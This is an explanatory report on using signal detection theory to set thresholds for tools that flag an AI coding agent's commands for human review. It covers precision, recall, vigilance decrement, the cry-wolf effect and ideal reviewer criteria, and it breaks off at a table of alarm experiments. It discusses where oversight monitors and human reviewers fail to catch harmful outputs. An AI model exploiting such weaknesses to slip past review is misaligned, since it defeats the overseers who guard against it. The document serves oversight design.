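# Signal detection theory and the cry-wolf effect: should a tool that flags AI outputs for human review favour recall or precision?

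## What do recall, precision and signal detection theory measure?

AI systems produce more text, code and actions than the people responsible for them can read. A common remedy is a tool that scores every output and flags the suspicious ones for a person to accept or reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, gives a way to measure how well the tool and the person can tell good outputs from bad. It separates this ability from how much evidence it takes for the tool to flag an output or the person to reject it.

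A software company might have an AI agent that edits code and runs commands on the company's servers. A tool gives each proposed command a suspicion score, and commands above a certain score wait in a queue for an engineer to review. The first command in the queue would delete a directory of old test files, which a colleague asked for, so the engineer accepts it. The next command looks much the same, but its directory also holds the only copy of a customer's records, which will be lost unless she notices and blocks the command.

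The tool flags any command that scores above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches nearly every dangerous command but fills the queue with harmless ones. Raising it shortens the queue but misses more dangerous commands. The threshold may also affect how well the engineer reviews the flagged commands, but this effect is harder to work out.

These arrangements are spreading partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, sometimes with the help of warning software. In one of its examples, a hospital's AI system looks for bleeding in head scans, other software flags possible misdiagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions.

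### Four outcomes and four rates

In this report, an output is bad if a correct and fully informed review would reject it. A bad output is a hit if the tool flags it and a miss if the tool lets it through. A good output that the tool flags is a false alarm. Psychologists call the remaining case, a good output that the tool doesn't flag, a "correct rejection". "Correct pass" would be clearer here, because the outputs the engineer rejects are the bad ones.

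Recall is the share of bad outputs that the tool flags, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Psychologists call this the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Alarm researchers call it the positive predictive value. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad.

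It is easy to confuse a low false-alarm rate with high precision. When bad outputs are rare the two come apart badly, and a tool that flags fewer than one good output in ten can still be wrong in 99 flags out of 100. The reason is visible in the formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If the base rate is tiny, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones, because it applies to a very large number of good outputs. As Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, an alarm with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate can therefore have a very low positive predictive value. They also assume that people who work with an alarm learn from experience roughly how often its alerts are right, but get no comparable sense of its hit rate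 or false-alarm rate. The engineer can likewise form a view of how many items in her queue were harmless, but she can't learn the tool's recall from the queue, because the bad outputs it misses never enter it.

### Two overlapping distributions

The classic statement of signal detection theory is a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets, but the underlying idea is much older. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated a sensation as a noisy measurement. Someone who repeatedly lifts a 20-gram weight and an 18-gram weight will sometimes report that the lighter one feels heavier. They are reporting what they felt, not guessing, because random noise in the nervous system made the lighter weight feel heavier on that occasion.

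Outputs in a review queue can be treated the same way. Each has some amount of evidence that it is bad, which is a score for the tool and an impression for the engineer. Bad outputs have more evidence on average, but a harmless deletion can look alarming and a disastrous one can look routine. Plotting how often each amount of evidence occurs, separately for good and bad outputs, gives two overlapping bell-shaped curves. The tool or engineer picks a point on the evidence scale, called the criterion, and classifies everything above it as bad. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs above it.

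Two numbers describe the whole arrangement. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point midway between the peaks to the point where the decision-maker draws the line. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

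Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a small case. The good curve (they call it noise) has its peak at 0 and the bad curve (signal) has its peak at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the decision-maker answers "bad" to anything above 0.5. That catches 93.32% of the bad items and wrongly condemns 30.85% of the good ones. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5. So d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, which recovers the distance between the peaks, and c is −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5, because the line sits half a standard deviation below the midpoint at 1. A negative c means a readiness to call things bad and a positive c means reluctance. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses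 this, so it is worth checking before comparing papers.)

Simpler measures, such as the percentage of correct answers, mix the two numbers. Wixted compares two people on a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, so they can tell old faces from new equally well. But the first gets 84% of answers correct and the second only 74%, because the second is much more willing to answer "old". The percentage of correct answers is close to useless when events are rare. If one output in a thousand is bad, a tool that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

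In 1949, before medicine had signal detection theory, L. H. Garland reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which his profession found disturbing and mysterious. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, part of the explanation was that the radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists were then advised to read all the images with a lenient criterion and re-read the positive ones with a strict criterion. Flagging AI outputs for human review follows the same two steps, except that a tool does the first reading instead of a person.

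The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ will change as the criterion moves, even when the underlying ability stays fixed. Checking this assumption requires graded scores rather than just yes-or-no decisions. A flagging tool usually produces such scores, so its developers can vary the threshold on a set of labelled outputs and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and machine-learning researchers routinely use it to assess classifiers.

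### One tool at two thresholds

Moving the threshold raises or lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. For a 2014 experiment, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, built four alarms with the same d′ of 2.32. The strictest caught 67% of the real events with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The others caught 75% with 5%, 85% with 10%, and 91% with 15%. All four are equally good by the theory's measure, though they would seem different to a person working with them.

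Suppose the software company's agent produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the flagging tool has a d′ of 3. The tool is a strong classifier by the usual standards of machine learning. It scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one about 98% of the time.

If the tool is set leniently, for 95% recall, z(recall) is 1.645. The false-alarm rate then has a z value of 1.645 − 3 = −1.355, which corresponds to 8.8%, or about 8,760 false alarms among 99,900 good outputs. If the tool is set strictly, to allow a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the z value of that rate is −3.09. This makes z(recall) 3 − 3.09 = −0.09, so recall is 46%.

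| | Lenient setting (95% recall) | Strict setting (0.1% false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged, of 100 | 95 | 46 |
| Good outputs flagged, of 99,900 | about 8,760 | about 100 |
| Total flags | about 8,860 | about 146 |
| Precision | about 1% | about 32% |
| Bad outputs left unflagged | 5, or 1 in 18,000 unflagged outputs | 54, or 1 in 1,900 unflagged outputs |
| The tool's c | −0.14 | 1.59 |

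At two minutes per flag, the lenient queue takes nearly 300 hours to review and the strict one takes about five. The exact figures assume that scores follow normal curves. This assumption matters most for the strict column, which depends on the far tail of the good distribution, where real scores may well not fit the curve. The general pattern doesn't depend on such details.

Improving the tool, unlike moving its threshold, can reduce false alarms without lowering recall, or raise recall without adding false alarms. If d′ rises from 3 to 4 and recall stays at 95%, false alarms drop from about 8,760 to about 925. If the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% instead, the tool finds 82 of the 100 bad outputs, up from 46. Developers can't make this improvement immediately, but they can change the threshold of the tool they already have.

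Precision, unlike d′, also depends on the proportion of bad outputs among those the tool checks. If 10% of the outputs were bad, the lenient setting would have a precision of about 55%, with no change to the software. Precision is also the base rate for the engineer's own task of reviewing flagged items. Roughly one flagged item in 93 deserves rejection at the lenient setting, and roughly one in three at the strict setting.

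The engineer's own hit rate is the share of bad outputs in her queue that she rejects. Multiplying it by the tool's recall gives the joint detection rate, the share of all bad outputs that the tool and reviewer catch together. With the strict setting, this rate can't exceed 46%, even if she never makes a mistake. With the lenient setting, it exceeds 46% once she rejects about half of the bad outputs in her queue. So high recall starts with a large advantage, and the case for high precision depends on how 8,760 false alarms affect the person reading them.

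### Three things that "loss of vigilance" can mean

People who review long queues of mostly harmless items may stop noticing the harmful ones. Experimental study of this problem goes back to 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare irregular movements of its hand and found that they detected fewer of them as time went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it can have quite different causes.

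Suppose the engineer starts the morning with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, so she rejects 84% of the bad outputs in her queue and 16% of the good ones. By late afternoon her hit rate has fallen to 69%. Three different changes could each cause this drop. If she has become worse at telling good outputs from bad, with d′ down to 1 and c unchanged, her false-alarm rate rises to 31%. If she can still tell them apart as well but wants more evidence before rejecting anything, with c up to 0.5, her false-alarm rate falls to 7%. If she is accepting about 18% of the items without reading them and judging the rest as she did in the morning, it falls to 13%.

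A manager who counts only the bad outputs the reviewer caught would see the same drop in all of these cases, and wouldn't know whether to send the reviewer home, change what she is told about how serious a miss is, or find out why she isn't reading. The false-alarm rate helps, but it isn't enough to identify the cause. A hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 13% give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.3, as if she had lost some sensitivity and become somewhat stricter, when neither is true of any item she read. Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of 75 years of this research, that stretches without attention are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

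They also describe a problem with measuring sensitivity in people who almost never raise a false alarm. If someone's false-alarm rate is already zero, a stricter criterion can lower only their hit rate, so their calculated sensitivity falls even though their actual sensitivity hasn't changed. A rate of exactly zero also has no finite z value, so analysts have to adjust the data before they can compute d′. One common adjustment adds half a count to the hits and half a count to the false alarms.

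Researchers still dispute how often sensitivity truly declines. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani tried to avoid these problems by varying the strength of the signal and fitting a curve to people's responses. Lapses then show up as misses of even the most obvious targets. Their study of 99 young adults, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), reported evidence for all three changes: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses. McCarley, Gyles, Hankey and colleagues, including Yamani, largely withdrew the claim about sensitivity in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026). They tested 356 people at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, conditions they had chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found stricter criteria and more lapses, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed data from an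 earlier study and found that its apparent sensitivity loss came from a misspecified model.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. In its 18-minute task, d′ fell sharply among people who got no feedback on their performance and less among those who did. But the experiment used overall hit and false-alarm rates, the measures most vulnerable to the problems described above, so the study of 356 people probably deserves more weight. Still, Klein and Feltmate think it unwarranted to dismiss sensitivity losses in every kind of task. If someone reading an agent's commands detects fewer problems over time, the safest starting assumption is that reluctance or inattention contributes at least as much as any lost ability to see them.

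### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

The tool influences the engineer both when it flags an item and when it does not. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system might have two corresponding dimensions. He developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting on a flag as if it were true, as when an engineer blocks a command because the tool flagged it. Reliance means treating the absence of a flag as proof that all is well, as when she lets an unflagged command through without looking at it.

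In principle, compliance should rise with precision, and reliance should rise with the share of unflagged outputs that are good. Under the example tool's lenient setting, a flag is weak evidence that an output is bad, but only one unflagged output in 18,000 is bad. Under the strict setting, a flag deserves to be taken seriously, but an unflagged output is about ten times as likely to be bad.

Signal detection theory puts both tendencies on one scale. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) defines compliance as a person's criterion without any tool minus their criterion on flagged items, and reliance as their criterion on unflagged items minus their criterion without any tool. If the engineer's criterion c is 0.5 on her own, 0.1 when she sees a flag and 1.2 when she sees none, her compliance is 0.4 and her reliance is 0.7. If both were zero,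 the tool would make no difference to her criterion. Usage varies, and Zuniga and colleagues, for example, swap the two terms.

The engineer can always check a flag, because she has the command itself in front of her. This isn't true of many of the situations for which researchers coined these terms. The crew of an aircraft, for example, may have no way to verify an icing alert, so they can only obey it or ignore it. Where other information is available, as Manzey and colleagues explain, a person can also check before deciding, though this takes time. When the engineer fails to comply with a flag, she will probably have checked the command too quickly to find anything, and will seldom have openly defied the flag.

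The cry-wolf effect is a decline in compliance in which people respond to flags more slowly, or less often, after many have proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) calls it the "false alarm effect" and includes a chapter on attempts to restore a warning system's credibility by explaining what had caused its false alarms. Some decline is sensible, since an ideal reviewer would also give less weight to a flag that is rarely true. The worry is that compliance will fall further than this and reviewers will miss real problems that the tool has flagged. The engineer would see about 92 false flags for every true one in the lenient queue, and about two in the strict queue.

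## What would an ideal reviewer do under each kind of tool?

Signal detection theory gives the exact weight that an ideal reviewer should put on a flag, provided she knows the tool's precision and the harm each kind of mistake does, and always chooses the option with the lower expected harm. She never gets tired or bored, so if she rejects very few flags from a low-precision tool, she has good reasons. A manager who sees the same behaviour in a real reviewer therefore can't assume that the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

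### From precision to a threshold

Before the engineer reads a flagged command, all she knows about it is that the tool flagged it. The chance that it is bad is therefore the tool's precision, which is about 1% in the lenient queue and 32% in the strict one. Reading the command then gives her an impression of how dangerous it looks. The useful measure of this impression is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often bad commands look like this than good ones do. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

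odds that the command is bad = [precision ÷ (1 − precision)] × likelihood ratio

Suppose a command has an alarming feature that is ten times as common among bad commands as among good ones. In the strict queue, the odds that the command is bad start at 1 to 2.15 and rise to about 4.6 to 1, so it is probably bad (82%). In the lenient queue, the odds start at 1 to 92 and rise only to about 1 to 9, so it is probably fine (10% chance of being bad). An engineer who blocks this command in the strict queue and accepts it in the lenient one may be right both times.

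Her decision also depends on costs. Accepting a command does harm only if it is bad, and rejecting it does harm only if it is good. She should reject it when the chance that it is bad, times the cost of passing a bad output, exceeds the chance that it is good, times the cost of wrongly rejecting a good one. Rearranging this gives the likelihood ratio above which she should reject:

β* = [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × [cost of wrongly rejecting a good output ÷ cost of passing a bad one]

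The asterisk marks an ideal value. An introduction by the psychologist Michael Landy, also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the general form of this rule from expected gains. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies it to alerts. The tool's recall enters the formula only through precision. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a person's compliance with alerts should not depend on how often the tool is right when it raises no alert.

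The last step is to turn β* into a criterion. If the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide, with peaks at −d′/2 and +d′/2, then the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is e raised to the power d′x. Setting this equal to β* and taking logarithms gives:

c* = ln β* ÷ d′

The reviewer's hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c*) and her false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c*), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology experiment, gives the same formulas for people who see every item, flagged or not, and so need a second criterion for unflagged items. The reviewer here needs only one criterion because unflagged commands run without her seeing them.

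### Equal costs and costly misses

Suppose first that the two mistakes are equally serious and that the engineer has a d′ of 2. The lenient queue holds 92.2 good commands for each bad one, so β* is 92.2. Dividing its logarithm, 4.52, by d′ gives a c* of 2.26. Her hit rate is Φ(1 − 2.26), or about 10%, so she catches about 10 of the 95 bad commands in the queue. The strict queue holds 2.15 good commands for each bad one, which gives a logarithm of 0.77 and a c* of 0.38. Her hit rate is Φ(1 − 0.38), or 73%, so she catches 34 of the 46 bad commands, more than three times as many as in the lenient queue.

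In the lenient queue, the ideal reviewer would block about 15 of 8,860 flagged commands and miss 85 bad ones that the tool had correctly flagged. This would look terrible to an observer, but nobody with a d′ of 2 could do better with these error weights, because blocking more commands would add more wrong rejections than it prevented misses.

But treating the two errors as equally bad makes little sense for this company. Wrongly blocking the deletion of some old test files delays a colleague by a few minutes, while letting the wrong deletion through can destroy a customer's records. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, β* falls by a factor of 100 in both queues, to 0.92 in the lenient one and 0.0215 in the strict one. Dividing their logarithms by 2 gives a c* of −0.04 and −1.92, respectively. The hit rates become Φ(1.04), or 85%, and Φ(2.92), or 99.8%. She now catches 81 bad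 commands with the lenient setting and 46 with the strict one.

| | Lenient, equal costs | Strict, equal costs | Lenient, miss costs 100 times as much | Strict, miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β* | 92.2 | 2.15 | 0.92 | 0.0215 |
| c* | 2.26 | 0.38 | −0.04 | −1.92 |
| Reviewer's hit rate | 10% | 73% | 85% | 99.8% |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate | 0.06% | 8% | 17% | 82% |
| Bad outputs caught, of 100 | 10 | 34 | 81 | 46 |
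| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 5 | 8 | about 1,480 | 82 |

So the better setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong rejection, even when the tool, the engineer and the outputs stay the same. The two settings catch the same number of bad outputs, about 45 each, when a miss is around 11 times as bad as a wrong rejection. But the lenient setting also produces more wrong rejections. When the harm from those is included, the lenient setting is better only if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad, and that is before counting the reading time.

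Landy says airport baggage screeners face the same two pressures. Bombs are very rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one is a disaster, so there is also reason to be lenient. In the engineer's lenient queue the two pressures almost cancel, because good commands outnumber bad ones 92 to 1 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

Because misses are so harmful, an ideal reviewer blocks about 128 of the 146 flagged commands in the strict queue. Her review adds little there, since blocking all 146 automatically would do almost the same total harm. Her review is worth far more in the lenient queue, where automatic blocking would stop 95 bad commands and 8,760 good ones. She lets 14 of the bad commands through in order to allow about 7,280 of the good ones.

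*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a model of security alerts, where the system acts automatically on any alert that analysts don't have time to review. In this model, more review always reduces the final number of false alarms, but it can also reduce detection, because analysts wrongly dismiss some of the real threats they review.

### The break-even rule

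The joint detection rate is the tool's recall times the reviewer's hit rate. Recall is 95% at the lenient setting and 46.4% at the strict one, so the lenient setting catches more bad outputs unless the reviewer's hit rate in the lenient queue is below about 49% (46.4 ÷ 95) of her hit rate in the strict queue. With equal costs, her hit rate is 10% in the lenient queue and 73% in the strict queue, a ratio of 14%, so the strict setting catches more. With costly misses, the rates are 85% and 99.8%, a ratio of 85%, so the lenient setting catches more.

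This rule holds whatever lowers her hit rate, so it also applies to reviewers who are far from ideal. Suppose misses are very harmful and she reviews the strict queue perfectly well. She would have to accept about 43% of the lenient queue unread before the lenient setting caught fewer bad commands than the strict one. Reluctance could have the same effect if it raised her criterion from −0.04 to about 1.03. A loss of sensitivity alone could not have this effect if she adjusted her criterion to it. Even if she couldn't tell good commands from bad at all, her best policy in the lenient queue would be to block everything, because one miss does more harm than 92 wrong rejections.

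*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies the same multiplication to payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. It simulates staff correcting these errors with an AI that flags suspicious cases. In one run, the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors and staff corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. In another run, these figures were swapped. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target in both runs, as one would expect, because staff correct 48% of detectable errors either way.

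The results differed slightly when staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Then 25 jurisdictions reached the target with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker staff. Staff could still find an error that the AI had missed during an ordinary review, but a flagged case was not reviewed again if they failed to correct it. A company that spot-checks unflagged outputs can likewise catch some of the errors that a strict tool misses.

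The lenient setting catches more bad commands but creates sixty times the work. When misses are costly, the engineer spends roughly 290 extra hours reading to catch about 35 more bad commands, or more than eight hours for each extra catch. That is a reasonable use of time if a bad command can destroy a customer's records, but an absurd one if it merely leaves a log file in the wrong folder. If the company can spare only the five hours that the strict queue requires, the engineer has about two seconds for each flag in the lenient queue, which is too little time to achieve a d′ of 2.

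### Why the tool's best threshold may not suit the pair

Instead of the 95% or 46% setting, the developers might choose the threshold that minimises the harm from the tool's own errors, as though it blocked commands without a human reviewer. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, described this as the usual design practice for alarms in cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two noisy detectors with partly overlapping information. In the model, overall performance depended heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring, and the best threshold for the alarm alone was not the best for the two together. They concluded that designers could greatly improve performance by considering the operator's workload when they set the threshold.

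Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, illustrate this with a smoke alarm. If an alarm that detects the faintest smoke goes off every time someone makes toast, people may learn to ignore it, and more of them may die than with a less sensitive alarm.

The software company's tool shows the same gap between the two thresholds. If a miss is still as bad as 100 wrong rejections and the tool acts alone, its β* is 999 ÷ 100, or about 10, because 999 outputs in every thousand are good. This gives a c* of 0.77 and a recall of 77%. If an ideal reviewer checks the outputs it flags, and reading time isn't counted, the best recall is about 86%.

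| Tool's recall | Flags | Bad outputs caught, of 100 | Good outputs wrongly rejected | Cost of all errors, in wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | about 146 | 46 | 82 | about 5,450 |
| 77% | about 1,250 | 75 | about 560 | about 3,080 |
| 86% | about 2,830 | 81 | about 920 | about 2,820 |
| 95% | about 8,860 | 81 | about 1,480 | about 3,400 |

A more lenient threshold can be worthwhile because the reviewer removes many of the extra false alarms. But when recall is raised to 95%, the queue becomes three times as long and even an ideal reviewer still catches 81 bad commands. The tool flags nine more of them, but because its precision is lower, she needs stronger evidence before judging a command bad, and she loses about as many catches as she gains.

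Including reading time changes the ranking. If reading one flag counts as much as one wrong rejection, which is plausible when both take a few minutes of someone's day, the total loss is about 4,320 at 77% recall, 5,640 at 86% and over 12,000 at 95%. The best of the four settings is then the one that suited the tool alone, though only by coincidence. If reading counted for more, an even stricter threshold would be better.

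Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, read Sorkin and Woods as favouring strict thresholds. On their reading, a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. They add that designers usually set low thresholds instead, because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. Comparison with the person alone is right for a pilot who could watch the traffic display without an alarm. It matters less for the software company, whose engineer would need over 3,300 hours to read all 100,000 outputs.

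The best threshold may also differ between reviewers. Gadala and colleagues tested this by having 47 people correct spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker, set to raise either more or fewer alerts. Which setting led to fewer errors depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On the easier passages, the more sensitive setting reduced higher-ability users' errors by 30%. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, which is a reason not to let reviewers choose a threshold by feel. The study counted misses and false alarms equally, so its results don't show which setting is best when a miss would be catastrophic.

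### When the tool and the reviewer share evidence

The calculations above assume that the tool and the engineer make independent mistakes. This means that among good commands, those with high suspicion scores look no more alarming to her than the rest, and the same is true among bad commands. Meyer and Kuchar make the same assumption in their analysis and warn that it will often fail. It very likely fails here, because a command that deletes a large directory on a live server will get a high score from the tool and alarm the engineer for the same reason.

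Shared evidence makes the false alarms harder to recognise. Suppose the tool's scores and the engineer's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 among good commands, and also among bad ones. Across all outputs the engineer still has a d′ of 2, but the good commands in her queue are now the ones that look most like bad ones. The gap between her average impressions of good and bad commands shrinks from 2 standard deviations to about 1.1 in the lenient queue and 0.7 in the strict one. It shrinks more in the strict queue because only the most convincing false alarms get past the threshold.

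If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal reviewer who allowed for all this would catch almost none of the bad commands in the lenient queue and about 14 in the strict one. If misses are worse, she would catch about 70 in the lenient queue and 46 in the strict one, so the lenient setting still catches more, but by a smaller margin.

Real reviewers may not allow for the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people treat an AI recommendation as independent of what they already know, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. The engineer, alarmed by a large deletion, might count the flag as further confirmation, although the tool had reacted to the same deletion. In the paper's model, an AI system helps when the overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, a weak system makes people's decisions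 worse, and only a sufficiently strong one helps. At high overlap, people do better without the AI's advice, however good it is, and once the AI is strong enough it should decide alone. Under the model's assumptions, the overlap also stays roughly constant as the AI improves, so a better flagging tool would not necessarily give the engineer more independent evidence.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this mistake among professional radiologists, who treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight. On average the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The software company could likewise give the engineer information the tool lacks, such as who asked for the deletion and whether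 another copy of the records exists.

### Do people move their criterion far enough?

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal reviewer has a c* of 2.26 in one queue and 0.38 in the other. Real people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples of this pattern, known as "sluggish beta", from laboratory detection tasks, factory inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection. According to Landy, one possible explanation is that people misjudge probabilities. Another is that the noise in their impressions doesn't follow a normal curve, in which case their behaviour may be closer to ideal than it looks.

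If the engineer adjusts her criterion too little, the result for equally bad mistakes can reverse, with the lenient setting catching more bad commands than the strict one. Suppose she moves her criterion only half as far from zero as she should, to 1.13 in the lenient queue and 0.19 in the strict one. In the lenient queue, she is then acting as if one flag in 11 were true, when the real figure is one in 93. She catches 43 bad commands there and 37 in the strict queue. But she also wrongly rejects about 145 good commands in the lenient queue, compared with 12 in the strict one, so the lenient setting is much worse overall if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

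People may respond poorly to a tool's flags even when they know its precision. In an experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. In some blocks, a red or green cue gave an automated verdict first, and after every trial the students learned whether they had been right. They still gave the cues too little weight. With the weaker cues, their d′ was 1.64 in the first aided block and 1.46 in the second, when they could have scored 1.93 by ignoring the image and following the cue. With the stronger cues, it was 2.05 and 2.39, against a possible 3.03. However, at least three quarters of the red cues were correct, so the experiment can't show how people respond when only one flag in 93 is correct. The engineer also has far fewer true cases to learn from than these students did.

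Other experiments have found the same inefficiency. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. People's performance came closest to the two least efficient of seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgments. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, aided performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If reviewers of AI outputs behave similarly, they will get less out of a high-precision tool than the calculations above suggest.

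Bartlett and McCarley also question whether people in such experiments shift their criterion. Someone who ignores the aid on some items and copies its verdict on others will seem to have a lower criterion after a positive verdict, even though she never combined that verdict with her own evidence. So it is risky to infer from the engineer's overall hit and false-alarm rates that she is reasoning like the ideal reviewer.

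Finally, Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator gains and loses whatever the whole system does. The engineer's gains and losses differ from the company's. When she blocks a harmless command, a colleague complains the same afternoon, but the loss of a customer's records may come to light months later and fall on someone else. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad for the company as a wrong rejection, but she acts as if it were only 10 times as bad. Then, even if she knows the tool's precision exactly and never tires, the number of bad commands she catches falls from 81 to 43 in the lenient queue and from 46 to 45 in the strict one.

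## Do false alarms make people slower and less likely to act on a flag?

An ideal reviewer reads every flag from a low-precision tool and rejects few, but a real reviewer may leave a flag waiting or dismiss it without looking. Experiments show that false alarms can cause both, and can also make people want more evidence before they act. The size of these effects depends largely on whether people can check an alarm and what else they have to do at the time.

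### Slow responses and skipped alarms

Breznitz's experiments, collected in *Cry Wolf*, measured fear. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them with another, while recording signs of fear such as heart rate. A cancelled threat made the next one less frightening. This shows that a false alarm can make later warnings less credible, but it doesn't show that people would miss more problems, especially when they are engineers working through a queue rather than volunteers expecting pain.

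Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, timed people's responses to warnings while they did a tracking task. The researchers paid participants for both accurate tracking and quick responses. Participants responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate precision, their response times formed a quick cluster and a slow one. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses dominated when at least 39% of warnings were true. Slow ones dominated at 25%, the lowest precision in the experiment.

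The separate clusters of response times suggest that people were choosing either to drop the tracking task at once or to continue it for a while. If false alarms had simply made them less alert, all the response times would probably have risen together. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payments on offer, so the delay was sensible.

The harm from such a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. The software company's flagged commands don't run until the engineer has reviewed them, so a slow response mostly just keeps a colleague waiting. If the agent ran the commands without waiting for review, a customer's records could be lost before the engineer responded to the flag.

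In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 students' background tasks with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, and measured how many they answered. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the precision, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered every alarm or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the background task made only a modest difference. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) described the same habit, which psychologists call probability matching, at the same three levels of precision.

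Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them will judge 62.5% correctly on average (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignores them all will judge 75% correctly. If missing a true alarm is bad enough compared with answering a false one, answering every alarm is better. However bad each error is, either ignoring every alarm or answering every alarm does at least as well as answering a random quarter.

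### When people can check an alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants to find out how people respond to alarms they can check. Participants in a simulated chemical-plant control room did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system always had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied the share of bad containers from 5% to 81%, so the alarms had a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Everyone practised with feedback and then learned the system's true error rates. Participants earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

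| Experiment | Participants | Checking an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response at 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | One | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | Takes about 8 seconds | One | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | Takes about 14 seconds | One | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | Possible | Two | Ignore it |

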